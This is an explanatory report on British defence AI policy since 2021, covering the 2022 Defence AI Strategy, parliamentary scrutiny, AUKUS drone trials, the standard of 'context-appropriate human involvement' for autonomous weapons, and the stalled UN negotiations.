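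Some defended the lack of a single owner for AI. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought an official responsible "just for AI" would produce conferences and abstract talk. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command, argued that the people fighting had to sit beside the programmers, and that they moved fastest when they bought their own tools. But he acknowledged that the MOD did not want to pay for cloud computing "15 or 50,000 times". James Black of the research institute RAND Europe had seen the Navy, Army and Air Force approach similar problems separately.

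The Defence Committee concluded that responsibility was spread too widely. It wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to lead the change, with Strategic Command keeping the services' systems compatible. This was close to Stringer's suggestion and would have put AI under someone all three services had to listen to.

### "Extreme and even existential risks"

The MOD promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise" from AI, which was unusual in a plan for adopting the technology quickly. Officials had in mind new weapons of mass destruction, accidents, and crises that escalate at machine speed. For example, two countries' automated systems might each react to the other's movements before anyone knew that the first movement was a malfunction. The MOD proposed talks with potential adversaries and codes of conduct to make such mistakes less likely.

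The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, responded within days, together with researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues welcomed the commitment, particularly the recognition that Britain's own use of AI could be dangerous. They were friendly critics who had commented on earlier drafts of the strategy and were working with the MOD.

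They could not see how the MOD would spot extreme risks in practice, so they proposed an advisory panel of specialists to identify them. They also suggested the "three lines" model that private companies use, in which one group of staff owns and manages a risk, a second oversees the first, and a third checks both independently. In a weapons project these might be the project team, a safety office at headquarters and an outside auditor. They wrote that the MOD should hire experts in AI safety and ethics as well as people who could build AI, and should set out in advance some cases in which it would not use AI.

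Whittlestone and colleagues disagreed with the MOD mainly over speed. The department kept promising to adopt AI "at pace" while relying largely on its existing safety rules, which they thought would often be insufficient for modern AI. They recommended "strategic patience" instead. The MOD had also promised a new framework for testing AI, which partly answered their concern but did not justify deploying AI before better tests existed.

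Some of the oversight arrangements came later. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued rules on "dependable AI", and each of its component organisations then nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. In June 2026 the department announced an AI Expert Advisory Group of technical, ethical, operational and "frontier" experts ("frontier" usually refers to the most advanced AI). The group resembles the panel Whittlestone and colleagues wanted, but its remit is much wider, so it will have to divide its attention between extreme risks and other issues.

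### AUKUS and the swarm trial

The leaders of Australia, the UK and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Its first pillar covers nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar 2 covers advanced technologies, including AI. Wallace's department, the MOD, carried out the British side of the deal and promised in the strategy to deepen work on AI through AUKUS.

The first big public result was a trial in Wiltshire in April 2023, which the MOD announced that May as a "world first". The three countries put their drones and ground vehicles into a "collaborative swarm" that used AI to detect and track military targets. Engineers exchanged AI models between the countries and retrained some of the models during flight. If the software kept missing a type of vehicle, they could try to correct it before the drones landed.

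The machines had some autonomy in searching and working together, but their task was only to find and follow the target. The trial was good evidence that the three countries could share software, but because it was a staged demonstration, it was much weaker evidence of how often the software would mistake a tractor for a tank.

In a second exercise in August 2024, drones from the three countries again worked together to identify targets. The same month, the governments loosened the export controls that had hindered technology sharing between them. Companies were still unsure whom to approach. The head of the Defence AI Centre led Britain's AI work under Pillar 2, yet techUK's members felt that the work had no "centre of gravity". In April 2025 the committee opened an inquiry into AUKUS, whose questions included whether Pillar 2's scope, funding and objectives were clear enough, according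 to BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2025).

### From Tempest to the Global Combat Air Programme

Tempest, a planned British fighter, dates from 2018, the year before Wallace took office. In July 2022 Wallace announced that a demonstrator aircraft would fly within five years. That December the British, Italian and Japanese prime ministers agreed to develop one aircraft together under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which would enter service from 2035.

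The British planned from the start for an "optionally crewed" aircraft, meaning one that could fly with or without a pilot aboard. The term doesn't specify how autonomous the aircraft will be, because a person on the ground could fly it by radio unless an enemy jammed the link.

Uncrewed aircraft were also to fly beside the fighter, carrying extra sensors or weapons. The MOD under Wallace initially set this plan back. In June 2022, the month the strategy came out, the RAF stopped Project Mosquito, its design for such an aircraft. It had concluded that smaller, cheaper drones looked like better value, which fits Wallace's case for cheap drones.

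GCAP's designers have left room for AI. Richard Berthon, the MOD's director of future combat air, told the Defence Committee that the designers had chosen an open architecture so that engineers could add capabilities later. The aircraft's autonomy in 2035 therefore depends largely on software that nobody has written yet. When Sarah Atherton, a Conservative MP, asked in March 2024 how the MOD would build human control into programmes like GCAP, Cartlidge talked about the Phalanx naval gun instead.

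### The Defence Committee's findings

Most witnesses thought the strategy had the right priorities. Their complaint was that the MOD had attached few targets or dates to them. It had written an implementation plan but not published it. Some promises were nevertheless specific enough to check, using the committee's report of January 2025 and the evidence that ministers and officials had given:

| Promise in 2022 | What happened |
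|---|---|
| Every part of defence to respond formally within six months | By the end of 2024 only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The Navy had a "roadmap" but kept it private. |
| Cloud computing for Secret data by the end of 2022 | The MOD missed the date. |
| Options for extra pay for AI specialists | A new pay framework gave some digital staff up to £18,000 a year more. |
| A head of profession and a skills framework for AI | The MOD appointed a lead for AI talent and skills in June 2024. The framework was still unfinished that December. |
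| A basic understanding of AI for all senior leaders | About 40 had joined a digital course by March 2024, with one session on AI. |
| A playbook of possible uses | The Defence AI Centre published it in February 2024. |
| A refreshed strategy after two years | By the end of 2024 the new Labour government had given no sign of revising the strategy. |

The committee called the problem a "say-do gap". Ministers and officers described AI as a technology that would transform war, but the department treated it as "a novelty or a niche interest". Few projects got beyond small experiments. Dear blamed the lack of funded contracts with clear specifications, which encouraged companies to produce pitches that were "PowerPoint deep". Several witnesses came from companies that wanted more MOD contracts, so they could be expected to say that the MOD awards too few. But Cartlidge did not claim that the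 department was fully AI-ready either, and told MPs he "would like to go a lot further".

He did report successes. AI was helping engineers at Yeovilton maintain Wildcat helicopters, which kept more of them available to fly. Lincoln added that the MOD had met 93% of the previous year's milestones in its digital strategy. The committee still found that the "Digital Backbone", the shared network and data system on which much of the AI would depend, was behind schedule. Presumably the missed milestones were important, or the milestones were easy to meet.

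Quin, who had launched the strategy, was also at the hearing, by then as a backbench member of the committee. He praised the new procurement rules but passed on the complaint that small firms found it easier to deal with the Pentagon than with the MOD. He asked how a tiny company with a brilliant idea would ever reach the people it was meant for.

The Defence Committee asked ministers to confirm whether they were keeping the strategy, to report on each objective and to publish an action plan. It published the government's reply on 4 April 2025 as *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025). More than a year later, the MOD's leaders were promising staff that action plans were on the way.

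### The memo and taskforce of June 2026

The Ministry of Defence made that promise in a memo to staff on 10 June 2026, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*. John Healey, then Defence Secretary, signed it with Chief of the Defence Staff Knighton and three other leaders. They announced a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and said each area of defence would respond to it with detailed plans. The ministry had used the same procedure in 2022, with disappointing results.

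The signatories promised "specific, measurable lines of effort" this time, but their list of actions did not yet meet that standard. It included AI in every major exercise, AI objectives for civil servants, and access to the most advanced models at all levels of secrecy "as soon as possible". The only deadline, one year, was for encouraging staff to use AI and take existing training courses. Several other items, such as better data and a revised skills framework, were unfinished work from Wallace's time.

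The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, launched alongside the memo, is a bigger change. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, which partly provides the leadership the committee had wanted. The UK Ministry of Defence announced that the taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls and will start with a small number of operational problems. Knighton said he was determined that it would not be "just another piece of window dressing".

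One of the taskforce's jobs is to bring AI into military planning, five years after soldiers first tried this at Spring Storm. If the 2021 tool was as good as the MOD reported, the hard part was evidently moving it from one exercise into ordinary use. The exemptions may help, but they also revive Whittlestone and colleagues' worry about moving too fast for testing to keep up. The MOD says the taskforce will work within strict policies and assurance processes.

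Healey resigned within weeks of signing the memo. The government's Defence Investment Plan, also published that summer, allocated £5 billion to drones, more than £5 billion to military AI and £1.8 billion to the Digital Targeting Web, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The campaign group, which opposes much of this spending, called the increases "eye-watering". AI still gets under 2% of the £298 billion total over four years, but Dear's waiting suppliers had lacked this kind of money. Wes Streeting, the second defence secretary since Healey, now has to turn the funding into contracts.

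## How much human control British policy requires over weapons

On 22 March 2021, when Wallace presented the Command Paper to the Commons, a Scottish National Party MP raised the issue of keeping a human in the loop. Wallace replied that Britain had been a leader in raising the subject at the UN. According to Parallel Parliament's *Integrated Review* (2021), he wanted countries to agree on a moral standard that would keep "a human in the loop at nearly all times".

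He did not explain "nearly", although a rule that a person must approve each attack is only as strict as its exceptions allow. Three months later he told the Defence Committee that better data processing would leave the decision to fire with a person, which sounds stricter. But in November Baroness Goldie, one of his junior ministers, used a looser phrase, telling the Lords that British forces "do not use lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". Computer Weekly covered the debate in *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons*. The following June, the MOD made "context-appropriate human involvement" its standard for autonomous weapons.

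### The five principles and Annex C

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence set out five ethical principles for AI, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. They apply to everything from office software to missiles:

- Human-centricity: staff must assess how a system affects people, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: it must be clear which people answer for a system and how they control it.
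- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it, and what it produces, well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must actively reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias and harm.
- Reliability: a system must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Most of this would apply equally well outside defence, for example in a hospital. The principle of responsibility matters most for weapons because the MOD attached a condition to it. A "duty holder", the person who answers for a system's risks, should not accept that responsibility unless they are satisfied that they can exercise enough control to match the risks.

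In Annex C, the MOD called it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. It said the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Earlier in the same document, however, it said it did "not rule out incorporating AI within weapon systems". It also said human involvement could mean live supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". A weapon could therefore select and attack a target without live supervision and still meet the British standard.

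### The case for flexible control

The MOD's argument starts with the claim that people are "unique moral agents" who remain responsible however autonomous a system becomes. The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which reported in December 2023, agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. But responsibility does not guarantee control, because the MOD can always name an officer who will answer for a drone's attack, even if the officer could not have predicted what the drone would hit. The rule about duty holders is a reasonable answer to this problem, provided that duty holders feel free to say no.

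The Ministry of Defence also argued that people can exercise "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without watching a system in real time. It expanded on this in February 2024 in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, writing that people are involved at many points in a system's life. It said qualified people test the system and train its operators before use, set its limits and monitor it during use, and investigate afterwards.

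These layers are useful, since good testing can prevent mistakes that an operator has no time to catch. But an engineer who chose the training images two years ago cannot know whether a bus is passing the target today. If every earlier decision counts as human involvement, a weapon could have a great deal of it and still attack without anyone having judged that particular attack. The Lords committee also wanted human control at every stage, but called it "particularly important for the selection and attacking of targets".

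The MOD's best argument is that protecting a naval ship from hypersonic weapons may require defences that detect a threat and open fire faster than a person could react. Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* extends the point to modern battle in general, arguing that people are dropping out of moment-to-moment decisions "not because anyone has chosen this" but because events move too fast.

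That is true for a crew under missile attack, but much less true for the side that launches an attack, which can often choose when and where to send its weapons and can hold back if it is unsure. The need for speed therefore justifies automatic defences better than it justifies autonomous attacks. The MOD partly conceded this in the policy, which said that systems could be very fast and accurate without handing "problematic levels of discretion or judgement to the AI".

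The MOD concluded that it should itself decide the right degree of autonomy and type of control in each case. In 2024 it added that a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment.

### Three cases

Many states and campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control", which means that people must understand an attack well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for it. The British government also uses the term. In its 2024 reply, it promised meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement", which implies that such involvement is enough to ensure meaningful control.

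The table compares the standards. The MOD itself gave the example of the ship, while the drone and the analyst are illustrations.

| Case | Human in the loop | Context-appropriate human involvement | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences fire automatically at hypersonic missiles | Fails | Passes, with suitable limits | Probably passes |
| A drone loses its radio link and selects targets within a set area (illustration) | Fails | May pass, depending on the limits | Passes only if the commander could foresee what the drone would meet |
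| An analyst approves AI-suggested targets in seconds (illustration) | Passes | Probably passes on paper | Fails if the analyst has no real chance to disagree |

A ship with automatic air defences is the easiest case. Armed forces have used such defences for more than 20 years, and POST, Parliament's science research office, cites an estimate that 89 countries have them. The crew know what sort of object the system will fire at, and they can limit when and in which direction it fires. If they had to approve each shot, they could lose the ship.

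The drone is a harder case, and a realistic one. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming interferes, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One Ukrainian model, the Saker Scout, looks for infantry and 47 preset categories of military equipment, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. A commander who sends such a drone to hunt for howitzers in a few empty fields has a fair idea of what it will do. Its behaviour is harder to predict when the targets are infantry, because the software would have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer carrying a shovel, and a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering.

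A limit on area also depends on the drone locating itself accurately. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had also discussed whether the drones had locked on to the wrong site by themselves, perhaps after jamming disrupted their navigation. If so, jamming, which is one reason to make drones autonomous, also defeated one of the limits meant to control them. The MOD could require a drone to abandon its attack when its navigation is disrupted, but some real targets would then be missed.

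The analyst meets the standard that sounds strictest but may have the least control, because someone with ten seconds and only the software's information can do little but agree. On 28 February 2026 an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 175 people. The targeting included input from Maven, an AI system run by Palantir. Neither Maven nor the people reviewing its data had flagged that the site was now a school, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. The strike allegedly relied on out-of-date data, so extra time might not have saved the school unless the reviewers also had newer information to check against.

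Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web that could put its own analysts in this position. The system will be able to rank targets and allocate them to weapons, "supervised by clever people", according to a description quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Those supervisors will still need time and a second source to check the targets. In 2022 the MOD applied its standard to weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which would leave out software that only recommends them. Its 2024 promise covers "AI-enabled military systems" in general, so the standard now applies to the analysts' software too.

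### The dispute over definitions

On the day the MOD published the standard, campaigners complained that it was vague. Richard Moyes, who runs the campaign group Article 36, thought it significant that the government recognised a line that machines should not cross, but found little detail about where the line was (*New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, 2022). That September, a member of the Lords asked whether the MOD would elaborate on the standard so that officers had guidance on which weapons and practices were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

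Some experts were more encouraging. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness told the Lords committee that the government had "made a good start" and that its phrase might gain some support, though it would be helpful to work through its meaning. According to the committee, that work would involve considering the factors that adequate control depends on: how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and where, when and for how long the system operates. The MOD listed similar factors in its reply but set no minimum for any of them. Nearly two years after adopting the standard, the MOD was still researching "the most effective ways to implement" it.

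The committee proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, after someone had switched it on, it could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force and no operator had to step in again. Weapons that made only some of those decisions themselves would count as "partially" autonomous. The government rejected both definitions, for two reasons:

- Campaigners and other states tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. The government considered this a threat to British defence interests, particularly with Russia at war in Ukraine.
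- The definitions describe what a machine could do rather than what its users allow it to do. A ban based on them might catch a weapon whose autonomous functions nobody ever used.

The second reason is good, but it supports writing a better definition. A drafter could define the weapon by how its users operate it, including any limits they set. The first reason is diplomatic and would apply even to a perfect definition.

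The UK Government's working definition, which it gave the UN in 2024, is that fully autonomous weapons operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, found that an older and stricter British definition seemed to cover only weapons controlled by a highly sophisticated future AI. The newer wording avoids that problem, but it is circular, because the MOD decides what involvement is appropriate and so any weapon it approves is by definition not fully autonomous.

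The government ended its reply by saying that the committee's message of caution "mirrors the MoD's approach to AI adoption". The committee had found that the MoD's claim to be ambitious, safe and responsible had "not lived up to reality". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) found little new in the reply, which is a fair criticism where definitions are concerned. But the government did accept that operators need training in both the technology and the law before they use autonomous weapons. It also agreed that a material change to a weapon could require a new legal review, though it did not say how much a system would have to learn before it needed one.

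### The ethics panel

The MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel played a large part in drafting the five principles. However, the MOD disclosed at the back of the policy that the panel had taken no part in making policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety. The experts the MOD had appointed to provide scrutiny therefore did not scrutinise Annex C before it was published.

The panel was well qualified. Its members included the director of the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, a former lead researcher on AI and autonomy at the UN's disarmament research institute, and Moyes. But it was not especially independent, since five of its 15 members, including the chair, worked for the MOD. It could only give advice, and it had met three times by June 2022.

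The Lords committee asked the government to publish the panel's minutes and extend the panel's remit to autonomous weapons. The government promised to publish the minutes and said it believed weapons were already within the panel's terms of reference. This makes the MOD's failure to ask the panel about Annex C in 2022 harder to excuse, because it apparently could have done so without changing any rules. By February 2024 the panel had met only three more times.

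### Nuclear weapons

The committee also wanted Britain to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications, the systems leaders use to receive warnings and send orders. Lord Lisvane, the committee's chair, told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence might inform political and military decisions, but leaving those decisions to AI risked escalation.

The government did not adopt the ban. It repeated an earlier public commitment that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, and said it was encouraging other nuclear states to promise the same. This commitment is firmer than Wallace's answer about other weapons, which he qualified with "nearly". But it still allows AI to process the warnings, so a prime minister with a few minutes to judge an AI-generated warning would face the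 same problem as the analyst, with far more at stake.

### From the 2024 rules to Al Carns

Later in 2024 the MOD issued detailed rules in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*. JSPs apply across the armed forces and the ministry. The MOD had told the Lords that the rules would cover governance, accountability, processes and reporting. The senior officers for responsible AI were part of these arrangements, and a report on their work followed in 2025. Naming officers makes it easier to find out who approved a system, but it doesn't limit how large an area a drone can search.

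Ministers kept using the 2022 standard. On 23 April 2026 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, wrote that the department "explicitly rules out" developing or using autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). Five weeks later Al Carns, the armed forces minister, seemed to say something different.

Carns told the Financial Times after a drone industry summit in Riga that he always maintained "there must be a human in the loop", but that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. He insisted that his views were consistent with government policy.

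Carns was right about that. The MOD had never promised a human in the loop for every attack, and Wallace had allowed for exceptions in 2021. Taking a person out of the loop is compatible with the 2022 policy if people have set adequate limits beforehand. But the Financial Times also reported that some officials wanted human involvement itself to be optional. That would change the policy, because under Annex C a weapon with no appropriate human involvement is unacceptable.

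His reason is weaker than his reading of the policy, because British forces must distinguish soldiers from civilians even when an enemy disregards the law. Such an enemy is more likely to use jamming and very fast attacks, however, and those are better grounds for autonomy, at least in defence. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly banned removing people from targeting decisions, but she thought doing so could put great pressure on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians.

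The government had begun a review of its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February 2026, saying the regulations had to be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, then moved quickly to obtain more of the technology. In August he signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, argued that the new government should add mandatory testing and be more open about how it uses military AI. Mandatory tests would help with the drone in particular, because the MOD could learn how often it strays or picks the wrong target before a commander has to rely on its limits.

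### No treaty in Geneva

The Lords committee called for a swift international agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, with a ban on those that could not comply with the law. The government answered that existing international humanitarian law was enough, but it wanted to discuss how that law applies. In March 2023 it had co-sponsored draft articles on preventing weapons that by their nature could not comply. It preferred to work through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

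Britain did not join the 42 members that said draft rules were ready for negotiation, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out. In October 2026, Britain also did not join an Irish-led call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate. France, Germany and Italy supported the call.

The convention's members met in Geneva that November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that members have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. Britain had refused to define autonomous weapons partly because it feared that a definition would lead to a ban. It prefers to address these weapons through the convention, where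 any member, including Russia, can veto a ban.
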